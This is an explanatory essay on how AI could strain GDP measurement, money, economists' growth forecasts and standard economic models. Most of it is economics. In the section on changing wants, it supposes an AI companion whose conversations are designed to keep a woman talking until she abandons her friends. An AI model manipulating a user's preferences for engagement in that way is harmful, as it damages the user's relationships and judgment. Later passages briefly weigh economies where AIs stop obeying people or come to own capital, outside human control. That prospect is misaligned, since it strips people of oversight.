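Dividends and basic incomes are paid in money, and the value of money depends on what it can buy. Statisticians measure this with price indexes, and they use the same method to calculate real GDP. This method works well when prices change by a few percent a year. If machines made some goods thousands of times cheaper while a haircut cost the same as before, the result would depend mostly on which set of prices the statisticians used.

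### How statisticians calculate real GDP

GDP in current dollars is the quantity of each final good times its price, added up over all goods. To see whether people have more things or just pay more for them, statisticians value the quantities of two years at the same prices.

Suppose people buy 50 machine-made goods and 50 hours of human services, all at $1. Machines then make 1,000 times as many goods, and the price of each falls 2,000-fold, to a twentieth of a cent. People now spend $25 on machine-made goods and still spend $50 on services, so the machine sector's share of spending falls from 50 to 33 percent. The growth of real GDP depends on the prices:

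| Prices | Old quantities are worth | New quantities are worth | Growth | Yearly growth if this took 12.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $100 | $50,050 | × 500 | 64% |
| New | $50.03 | $75 | × 1.5 | 3% |
| Geometric mean of the two results | | | × 27 | 30% |

Both sets of prices are valid. At old prices, the 50,000th machine-made good counts for a dollar, the same as the first, although nobody would pay that for it now. Even the first counts for only a twentieth of a cent at new prices, although people used to pay a dollar for it. The Fisher index is a compromise, the geometric mean of the two results.

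We therefore learn little about what an economy would be like from a forecast of "30 percent growth". In this example, people have a thousand times as many machine-made goods but no more hours of human care. At this rate, the size of the economy also depends heavily on how growth compounds. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell calculates that 25 years of 30 percent growth makes an economy about 700 times larger if growth compounds once a year, and 1,800 times larger if it compounds continuously.

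The choice of index would also affect people's incomes. Suppose a law ties a $30,000 pension to the price level, and a pensioner spends half of it on machine-made goods and half on human services. An index based on what people used to buy falls by half, so her pension drops to $15,000, which still pays for everything she had before. The Fisher index falls 97 percent, so her pension drops to about $820. That could buy 1.6 million machine-made goods, but at most 820 hours of human care instead of 15,000.

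The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to calculate growth at the prices of one fixed year. It stopped because the results were "highly sensitive to the arbitrary choice of the base year" and collapsing computer prices had made this worse, according to a 1995 article quoted in a comment under *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The agency now compares each year with the next and multiplies the results together, which economists call chaining. If prices and quantities in the example changed at steady rates, yearly chaining would give growth of about 18-fold instead of 27-fold.

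### Why the path matters

Chaining removes the need for a base year, but it makes the result depend on the order in which things happen. Over any short period, real growth is the average growth of all quantities, weighted by what people spend on each:

g = σ₁·g₁ + σ₂·g₂ + …

Here σ is a good's share of spending and g on the right is the growth rate of its quantity.

Two economies can start out identical and end up identical, with the same prices, yet one can grow to four times the size of the other in measured real GDP because different people held the money in between. Suppose half of the population always spends 80 percent of its budget on machine-made goods and the other half always spends 20 percent. Over ten years, the quantity of machine-made goods grows tenfold and human services do not change. Both groups have equal money before and after the ten years. If the first group has all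 the money during those years, real GDP grows 6.3-fold. If the second group has it, real GDP grows 1.6-fold.

Trammell concludes from cases like this that real GDP is "not a quantity". The problem disappears only if everyone has the same tastes, those tastes never change, and people spend the same fraction of their income on each good however rich they are. Real tastes don't meet the last condition, which economists call homotheticity, since a billionaire spends a much smaller fraction of his income on food than a hungry person does. Without these conditions, Trammell says, any growth figure can result from some path between the same two endpoints, even with perfect data. Anson Ho, who interviewed him, would still call real GDP a quantity, because physicists also measure things that depend on the path, such as the work done in moving an object. That is a fair point about the word, but a number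 that depends on the path cannot measure how rich an economy is.

Measured growth can even slow because life has improved. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes an economy that makes only food, 5 percent more each year, until someone invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1 percent a year. If people came to spend half their money on quartets, growth would drop to 3 percent. After 20 years, real GDP would have grown by 81 percent instead of 165 percent, although people would eat just as much and have music as well. If the quartets then vanished, real GDP would fall further instead of returning to the higher path.

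Trammell accepts that real GDP is a good guide to which countries are more prosperous today and which decades were more prosperous in the past. But he objects to using it to choose between possible futures. Given two futures up to 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

He also shows that full automation would not necessarily make measured growth explode. In one of his models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already are. By then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, so real GDP grows at a constant rate forever. Trammell thinks it would be strange if this kept growth as low as today's indefinitely, but he finds it plausible that measured growth could look unremarkable for a while after the world had started to look very different.

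### New goods, free goods and better goods

A new product has no price in the year before it existed, so ordinary price comparisons between years miss the gain from its arrival, which can be large. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* guesses that in 1960 the equivalent of any one of several modern products would have cost an average person at least a hundred years' income, if anyone could have made it.

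Free products add nothing to consumer spending. Drivers used to buy navigation devices, and now many use a free map on their phones, so a useful service has largely dropped out of GDP. Household robots could have a similar effect. A restaurant meal counts in full, but if a robot cooks the same meal at home, GDP includes the robot, the groceries and the electricity but not the cooking.

Better data could fill some of these gaps. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) adds the value of new and free goods to GDP, using experiments that give people a reason to answer honestly about what something like Facebook or a smartphone camera is worth to them. Companies' accounts leave other gaps. Epoch AI estimates that the missing Nvidia income has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that this effect could reach 2 points by 2028. But Trammell points out that even with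 perfect data, the change in real GDP between two dates would still depend on the path prices and quantities took between them.

Changes in quality are even harder to measure. When a computer or car improves, statisticians treat it as a bundle of features and compare prices for the same features. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a blog post, puts the quality-adjusted growth of AI at more than 2,000 percent a year, or about twentyfold. Suppose that in a $1,000 economy, consumers' spending on AI doubles from $5 to $10 while the quality-adjusted quantity grows twentyfold, and nothing else changes. Real GDP then grows by 9.5 percent at old prices, 1 percent at new prices and 5 percent by the Fisher index. A sector that receives at most 1 percent of spending could therefore determine whether GDP figures show a boom. The quality adjustment matters less if businesses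 buy the AI, because GDP then includes it only through what they sell.

Computing is a long-running real case of the two-good example. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, measures the share of GDP instead and finds a fall from about 3 to 2 percent over 25 years. The price of computing has fallen faster than its quantity has risen, so the same growth in computing now adds less to GDP growth. If computing power grows 40 percent a year, it adds 1.2 percentage points to GDP growth at a share of 3 percent and 0.8 points at a share of 2 percent. Patel takes the recent rise in chip rents as a sign that AI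 may be reversing this trend.

### Whether money would become irrelevant

Elon Musk draws a much stronger conclusion from abundance. "Money won't matter in 2036," he told *The Economist*, according to *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade* (Oluka, 2026). He argues that people want money only to buy goods and services, and that robots and AI will provide more of these than anyone can consume.

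This may come true for many goods. Cafés already give away tap water because it costs almost nothing. But cheap water did not make money irrelevant, because people spend the savings on things that are still scarce. In the two-good example, human services eventually account for two thirds of all spending. Money would still determine who gets those services and the beaches.

Prices also help people coordinate when they know different things. Suppose that on a windless evening a power grid can supply 60 units of electricity instead of the usual 100. A hospital wants 20 units, each worth $5 to it. A factory wants 40 units worth 60 cents each, and a data center wants 40 worth 25 cents each. At the normal price of 10 cents, they want all 100 units. If the price rises to 40 cents, the data center postpones its work and the others get all they need. The data center doesn't have to know about the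 wind, and the grid operator doesn't have to know what anyone is using the power for. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945.

Better AI would solve only part of the planner's problem. A powerful computer could instantly work out the best use of the electricity if it knew what each unit was worth to everyone. But the data center's owner knows what a unit is worth to her better than the planner does, and she would gain by exaggerating. Having to pay 40 cents a unit discourages that. AI agents working for different owners would have the same reason to exaggerate, so they would still need prices and something to pay with.

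If a single system controlled every machine and all its parts shared their information and goals, the parts would not need to pay each other. The system could allocate electricity directly, much as a company moves materials between its own workshops. It would still have to keep track of the opportunity cost of electricity, which would serve as a price. It would also have to find out what people wanted, and if it did this by giving everyone 1,000 points a month to spend as they liked, the points would be money.

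Business Chief's *Elon Musk*, a trade-press article, quotes two other remarks by Musk on the subject. He said a trillion dollars would be useless on a desert island because there is no labor there to allocate. A castaway has nobody to trade with, so the comparison fits an economy run by a single system, but not one with millions of separately owned AIs. He also said energy "will be the true currency". If a loaf of bread cost one kilowatt-hour, it would still have a price, and someone without any kilowatt-hours would still go hungry.

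Particular currencies are much less secure than money in general. People accept dollars partly because they need them to pay American taxes. If machines did most of their business in credits for computing time, and the government could no longer tax the machines, a retired couple with $500,000 in the bank might find that few sellers would accept their dollars.

### When machines can change what people want

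A person's purchases can show whether she is better off than a year ago only if her wants have stayed roughly the same. Advertisers have always tried to change what people want, and an AI that talked to someone every day and remembered everything she said might be far better at it.

Suppose Maria would pay up to $10 a month for an AI companion, which costs her $5, and up to $200 a month to keep seeing her friends. After a year of conversations designed to keep her talking, she would pay $300 for the companion and $20 to see her friends, and she has stopped seeing them to spend every evening with the companion. Leaving aside the $5 fee, she has lost $190 a month by her old tastes and gained $280 by her new ones. A survey now, of the kind that Collis and colleagues use, would record a large benefit from the companion. Averaging the two results, as the Fisher index does with prices, would not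 help much, because the average gain would be larger the more persuasive the companion was.

The same question affects the demand for human services. In the interview with Patel, Imas mentions the argument that people will prefer AI therapists once they get used to them. He suggests that evolution might prevent this, since people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel answers that this depends on how people reproduce in the future. Imas says he is not making a prediction. The evolutionary argument is also weak over short periods, because natural selection takes generations, while an app can change someone's habits in months.

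New products could also change how much people care about staying alive. People usually spend a larger fraction of their income on medicine and safety as they get richer. Trammell warns in the Epoch AI interview that inventions that are enjoyable enough, such as "wires to the head" that produce intense pleasure, could reverse this and lead people to accept a higher risk of disaster.

As an alternative to GDP, Trammell favors tracking how well off people are with a measure that combines interest rates with the value of a statistical life. If 1,000 people each want $10,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, that value is $10 million. Because it depends on what people want, a machine that changed their wants could change the value too. Trammell also proposes energy consumption as a measure of how fast we use up the universe's resources. Persuasion cannot distort a reading of energy use,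 but the reading does not show whether anyone benefits.

Statisticians could judge a product by what people say they want before they try it. Maria's companion would then count as a loss. Teaching adults to read might too, since someone who has never read a novel may have little idea how much she would enjoy one.

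## Whether economic forecasts take the scale of change seriously

Economists usually forecast real GDP to estimate how much AI will change the economy, though it is a flawed guide to prosperity. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, slower than its growth of about 4 percent a year between 1951 and 1973.

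### The survey

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The researchers also questioned 52 people who work on AI at companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and used the answers of 121. In its public summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute calls the 69 economists "leading economists", but only two of them came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had approached. The rest were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This lowered the growth forecast for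 the late 2040s from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

The researchers described three ways AI might develop by the end of 2030. Respondents then estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to pick each one as the closest match to reality:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
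| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Runs labs with human assistants and improves existing inventions | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts' probability | 38% | 46% | 16% |
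| Superforecasters' probability | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public's probability | 41% | 41% | 18% |

An ability counted only if an AI system could do the task about as reliably as professionals and for no more than the 2025 salary of a person who spent the same time on it. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents still had to judge how quickly firms would use it.

The economists' median forecasts were:

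| | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Labor share (nonfarm business) | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

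In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected 5.3 percent growth, the public 4.5 percent and superforecasters 4.0 percent. Labor force participation in 2050 is 4.2 points lower in the economists' rapid scenario than in their slow one, a difference of about 11 million people. The economists expected the economy to more than double, but the median household's income to rise by only 24 percent.

In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also cited trade wars, climate change, an aging population, falling immigration, and the time it takes to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. Some thought that rapid progress could itself reduce growth by causing unrest, war or large numbers of people to leave work. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific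 breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, and some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure.

The economists' preferred policies match their forecasts. Among the economists, 72 percent supported retraining for displaced workers, 37 percent supported a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, and 14 percent supported a job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public who supported a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if AI destroys some jobs and leaves others, but it would do little for people if cheaper machines could replace them in every job they could do.

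### How far the estimates are apart

The survey forecasts fall between two groups of published estimates that Karger and colleagues review. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can affect are low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the most exposed countries over ten years.

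Korinek has modeled an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year and wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labor.

Small differences in yearly growth lead to large differences in GDP over 25 years. The table adds each estimate of AI's effect to growth of 2 percent a year, the economists' median for the slow scenario. It counts productivity gains as GDP gains and assumes that the gains estimated by Acemoglu and the OECD last ten years.

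| Forecast | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2% a year, little effect from AI | 1.64 |
| Acemoglu | 1.65 |
| Penn Wharton | about 1.7 |
| OECD | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Economists, all things considered (2.5% a year) | 1.9 |
| Economists, rapid scenario (3.5% a year) | 2.4 |
| AI experts, rapid scenario (5.3% a year) | 3.6 |
| Korinek's AGI scenario (18% a year) | 63 |

Much of this spread comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu asks what systems like today's will do over the next few years, whereas Korinek assumes machines that can do all work, so both results could be right. The survey's rapid scenario is more puzzling because its AI resembles Korinek's but its forecast growth is much closer to Acemoglu's.

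### Whether 3.5 percent fits the rapid scenario

The rapid scenario falls slightly short of transformative AI, since people still set the "high-level vision". If the work that remains for people is a bottleneck, growth could be modest even though machines do nearly everything else. We can check how modest with the formula behind Jones and Tonetti's calculation for half of all paid work. If AI takes over work that makes up a share s of GDP and does it at no cost, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, GDP is multiplied by

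(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Suppose AI does 90 percent of paid work, which is about 60 percent of GDP, and that this takes 25 years:

| Elasticity between tasks | GDP is multiplied by | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 points |
| 0.75 | 15.6 | 11.6 points |

The economists expected growth to be 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, about the same difference as in the top row. So 3.5 percent growth fits the scenario only if tasks are very strong complements and the output of all other tasks stays the same. Those conditions are hard to reconcile with a scenario in which robots can do everything in a factory and AI researchers do years of work in weeks.

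The economists probably did not imagine AI doing 90 percent of paid work, even by 2050. They expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work, with unemployment at 6 percent. They also expected office and professional jobs to employ 20 percent of the labor force, the same as today, even though AI in the scenario outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper by 2030. Their forecasts therefore depend on firms making little use of these abilities for another 20 years.

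Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI testing organization METR, argues in his unfinished essay *Taking AGI Literally* that slow adoption cannot explain such low growth. He assumes there will be 100 million AIs in 2030, roughly one for every advanced AI chip he expects to exist by then. Each can do any human job, and their number doubles every year. If all of them worked in the United States, they would add 60 percent to a labor force of about 167 million. If output scales with labor to the power of two thirds and there is no new capital, output would rise by 37 percent. Cunningham writes that output rises by a third each time labor doubles, but this formula gives 59 percent. Five years later there would be 3.2 billion AIs, and output would be 7.4 times what people alone could produce. New capital and faster research would add to this, so he expects output to roughly double every year before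 long.

He then supposes that adoption is very slow, so that each year the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between what it produces and what it could produce. At that rate, a fixed gap would take 20 years to halve. But if potential output doubles every year, the gap keeps growing:

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 3% |
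| 2 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 21% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 55% |

If potential output grew by 10 percent a year instead of doubling, the same delay would hold average growth over the first 20 years to about 4 percent, close to the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent. Slow adoption is therefore a good defense of that forecast if AI makes potential output grow by 10 percent a year, but a poor one if potential output doubles every year.

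The rapid scenario does not specify which of these is right. An AI that does a paralegal's work for exactly a paralegal's salary meets the survey's rule, but a law firm would gain little by using it. The effect on output depends on how many such systems there are and how fast their cost falls. Cunningham points out that the scenario describes 2030 and leaves 20 more years of progress, during which the cost of running such an AI could fall a great deal.

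Physical limits are a weaker defense of such slow growth forecasts. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually hold back growth. But the economists expected output to multiply by about 2.4 in 25 years, and it grew that much in the 22 years after 1951 without exhausting any of these resources. The time it takes to build power plants and robot factories could explain slow growth until 2030 much better than slow growth in the late 2040s.

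Aging matters even less. If the share of adults in the labor force fell from 62.6 to 55 percent, the loss of workers would lower annual growth by only about a third of a percentage point. The loss would also make machines that can do those workers' jobs more valuable.

Regulation is harder to dismiss as a limit on growth. Cunningham argues that rules would have to hold output further and further below its potential, and that people would have ever stronger reasons to evade them. But a country can require a licensed human in every clinic, classroom and courtroom for a long time, and voters may well want that. If these services are bottlenecks, restrictions on a few sectors could slow the whole economy.

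Some respondents may have forecast moderate growth because they thought AI could cause either a boom or a catastrophe. Cunningham replies that their range of forecasts should then be much wider. The median economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 0.4 percent, all things considered, and a 10 percent chance that it would be below 1.0 percent in the rapid scenario. The economists thus expected rapid AI progress to make very low growth less likely. The growth rate they gave a 10 percent chance of exceeding rose only from 5 to 7 percent, far below Korinek's 18.

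Karger and colleagues suggest another reason for the modest forecasts. The survey website displayed a graph of past growth next to the question, and respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth. Asking a second group without the graph would test this.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Cunningham wrote in 2025 that the disagreement between optimists and skeptics "is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 and found that about 84 percent reflects each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16 percent comes from disagreement about how much the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario is likely.

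This result partly follows from the modest growth forecasts. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 10 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent. If both expect growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario and 2.5 percent otherwise, their average forecasts are 2.6 and 2.8 percent, so their disagreement about AI barely affects their forecasts. If both expected 18 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the averages would be 4.1 and 7.2 percent.

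Respondents may also have imagined different worlds for the same scenario. If one pictured AI slightly beyond the moderate scenario and another pictured machines far better than any person, some of their apparent disagreement about economics would be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The sample may also have missed people who expect the most extreme progress, and Cunningham's explanation may fit them better.

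### Growth, jobs and AI revenue so far

The aggregate figures show no break from the past. According to Karger and colleagues, US growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and 62 percent of adults were in the labor force in February 2026, down slightly from a year earlier. This is weak evidence against the faster forecasts, since even in the adoption example growth is only 3 percent in the first year. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell, who helped write the survey paper, gives another reason to expect a delay and then a sudden jump: automating one step of a job may save no time until AI can also do the next one.

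Young workers are the clearest exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other groups. In the August 2026 update, the gap was 19 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Davis reported in 2026 that employment in highly exposed US sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages there had not fallen. If competition from machines had already put a falling cap on pay in these sectors, wages would have dropped too.

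AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was about $10 billion in June 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure about seven times as high, although *The Business Times* had reported just over $40 billion in August. But $70 billion is only about 0.2 percent of US GDP. Revenue could grow sevenfold again and still be less than 2 percent of GDP, so AI companies' sales can grow fast for years while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

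### How earlier forecasts of AI progress have held up

Nobody can score the survey's main forecasts until 2030, but the slow scenario already looks too pessimistic about software. In that scenario, AI in 2030 can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. When the survey began, METR's highest result was a few hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work for a client, and the slow scenario also covers robots and novels, so the comparison does not rule the scenario out.

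Other evidence also suggests that forecasters expected too little AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In February 2026, respondents in the institute's separate long-running panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. That would make sense if they believed that AI's abilities have little effect on growth.

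Economists' record on very large changes is not reassuring either. Cunningham quotes the economist John Horton, who says that many of the best postwar economists predicted the Soviet Union's future less accurately than an ordinary member of the John Birch Society, a fiercely anti-communist American group. Horton means this as a reason for humility, which applies equally to economists who predict explosive growth.

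### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The fastest growth forecasts usually assume that AI will speed up AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which this progress would accelerate without additional researchers or computing power. When METR (2026) discussed the paper in July, it explained that it wants to know this so that it can forecast how capable AI will become.

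Their basic model has two feedback loops. Existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find better ones, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. A loop's strength is the percentage by which it raises the flow of new improvements when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. The growth rate of efficiency rises by itself only if the two strengths add up to more than 1. If the first loop's strength is 0.4 and the AI loop's is 0.5, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 7 percent. If the AI loop's strength is 0.7 instead, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7 percent.

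Using an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9 percent per point and four times as productive at 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and they think the 9 percent figure has been rising.

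Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. Ideas might become harder to find, or experiments might need more chips than companies could buy. AI might also improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as optimizing its own training, without improving much at nursing or construction.

A slow start would not rule out acceleration either. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. When organizations share their improvements, research across the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company's research does.

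The 9 percent estimate is therefore evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration today, but it does little to support a forecast of 3.5 percent for the 2040s. Cunningham's 100 million AI workers would raise output enormously even if they never improved their own software, as long as companies could keep doubling their number.

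## Whether standard economic models can describe such an economy

Cunningham and the economists he criticizes expect very different growth rates, but they describe the future with the same few quantities, such as output, labor and capital. In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, the AI researcher who calls faith in shares wishful thinking, argued that most economic modeling of a world with AGI is irrelevant or misleading, because advanced AI may make its assumptions false. His two examples, Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity and the essay by Trammell and Patel, reach nearly opposite conclusions.

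### Kulveit's objection

An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations that connect them. The production function in the first section describes a whole economy with capital, labor and two constants. Kulveit thinks choosing the numbers is the hard part and solving the equations is comparatively easy. He seldom doubts the math, but an economist may reach a conclusion by intuition and then pick assumptions that lead to it. There are so many possible models that a colleague with different intuitions could have found equally correct math for a different conclusion.

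The results of wage models depend heavily on their assumptions. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls to zero, while in one of Jones and Tonetti's cases it rises to 100 percent because a few percent of tasks are always done by humans. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* also attributes the range of growth forecasts to different assumptions.

Economists often debate assumptions like these, but Kulveit worries more about those so basic that papers never state them, such as that only people consume, that their wants are fairly stable, and that courts enforce property rights. He asks readers to imagine a macroeconomics of children aged ten and under. Its equations for pocket money might be correct, but parents would still control most of what the children own and influence what they want. He suspects people could end up in a similar position beside much more capable AIs.

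Kulveit accepts that the usual assumptions survived earlier technologies that people expected to transform society, such as free access to most human knowledge. But economists have had to change their variables before. Korinek points out in a lecture that land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution. Populations grew until most people could barely feed themselves, so a model with only capital and labor would have left out what kept them poor. He adds that no economic law guarantees that technology will always create jobs, though it did for two centuries while human work was the bottleneck.

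### Two sound methods and a misuse

Kulveit sees two sound ways to reason about such an economy. One is to follow every consideration that could change the answer, even outside economics. For example, if a forecast depends on private property, its author has to think about governments, and if governments depend on force, the author also has to think about military technology. The other is to model one narrow piece of the economy and say clearly where the model stops applying.

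He objects to people who present a model's limited result as a broad conclusion. An economist may state a paper's limits carefully, while blog posts and social media repeat its conclusion without them. When critics attack the broad conclusion, its defenders can defend only the equations, which are correct.

Trammell and Patel write that their essay only explores what follows if Piketty's model applies once capital alone drives growth, and that they won't connect this with every other thought about AGI. But their subtitle calls Piketty "probably right about the future", and Patel recommended the essay by writing that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality". Someone who read only those lines would mistake the essay's conditional argument for a forecast.

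Kulveit wants economists who model the future to answer four questions. Korinek, whom he names as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistake, answers most of them differently from Trammell and Patel:

| Question | Trammell and Patel's essay | Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model |
|---|---|---|
| Do AIs act on goals of their own? | No, they work for their owners | Yes |
| Do AIs consume? | No | Yes, and the state cannot tax it |
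| Do AIs own capital? | No | Yes, one AI owns all of it |
| What kind of government is there? | A democracy that can tax capital if countries cooperate | A state that always collects its tax |

Korinek and Lockwood drop three of the usual assumptions, but they still take the state's power for granted. Trammell and Patel at least argue for their answer to the last question. Imas told Patel that none of his and Trammell's models include political economy, meaning how economic change and politics affect each other.

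### Ten assumptions at 60 percent

Kulveit illustrates the danger with a calculation. Suppose an analysis leaves out ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result, and the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right. Raising 0.6 to the tenth power gives about 0.006, so he concludes that the analysis holds in 0.6 percent of possible worlds.

The multiplication is valid only if the ten assumptions are independent. But whether people remain the main owners of capital, whether courts protect them and whether governments can tax AI companies all depend on whether AIs obey people. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that they do, in which case each of the ten assumptions is 90 percent likely to hold. Otherwise each is 15 percent likely. Any single assumption still has a 60 percent chance, but the chance that all ten hold is much higher:

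| How the assumptions are related | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| Some of them contradict each other | 0% |
| Independent | 0.6% |
| All depend on whether AIs obey people, as above | 21% |
| All hold or fail together | 60% |

Kulveit worries that economists sometimes combine conflicting assumptions, as in the top row. Ben Thompson, whom Zvi quotes, finds it odd that AI would become so capable yet remain under human control and today's property law. If greater ability makes control harder, the probability of both is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

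The 0.6 percent is the chance that every assumption holds, but the conclusion can be right even when some assumptions fail. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question using two assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of holding, and each failure reverses the answer. Both assumptions hold 36 percent of the time. Both fail 16 percent of the time, and the two reversals cancel out, so the answer is right 52 percent of the time. With ten assumptions, it is right almost exactly half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. If it were right only 0.6 percent of the time, the opposite answer would almost always be right.

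Many of the assumptions could fail without reversing a model's conclusion. One reader of Kulveit's argument pointed out that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labor share do not seem to depend on whether AIs consume or influence what people want. If only three of the ten assumptions matter for a conclusion, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 22 percent. Kulveit replied that he put the chance that the central assumptions are true at about 1 in 1,000 for Acemoglu and 1 in 100 for Trammell and Patel. These are personal estimates, and he did not say which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

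### The premises in Trammell and Patel's essay

Zvi lists eight premises behind the forecast of ever-growing inequality in Trammell and Patel's essay, and two more about government that their tax proposals need. He is unsure whether they intend the last one.

| Premise | What Trammell and Patel do with it |
|---|---|
| Machines can replace all human work | Defend it, without a date |
| The rich earn higher returns | Defend it, but say AI could narrow the gap |
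| Families can protect their fortunes for generations | State it as a condition and expect more trusts |
| Governments redistribute little | State it as a condition and hope to prevent it |
| Humanity survives and thrives | Set it aside |
| People remain the main owners of capital | Assume it |
| People invest sensibly among far more capable minds | Expect AI advisers to do it for them |
| Others respect property at any scale | Assume it |
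| Governments can tax capital | Defend it, if countries cooperate |
| Voters keep control of the state | Argue that it is possible but not automatic |

Zvi agrees that inequality would grow without limit if the first eight premises held, and calls this basic math, but he doubts they would hold. Trammell and Patel give their most specific forecast for the premise of full automation. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined answers gave a 25 percent chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100.

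Trammell and Patel say least about who would own the capital. They expect charitable trusts to own more and more of it, and Zvi finds it funny that they never consider AIs as owners. They also expect AI advisers to invest for people, but this solves the problem of limited human judgment only if the advisers are loyal to their clients. They ask whether society should keep private property or let the state own all capital, but not who would enforce either arrangement.

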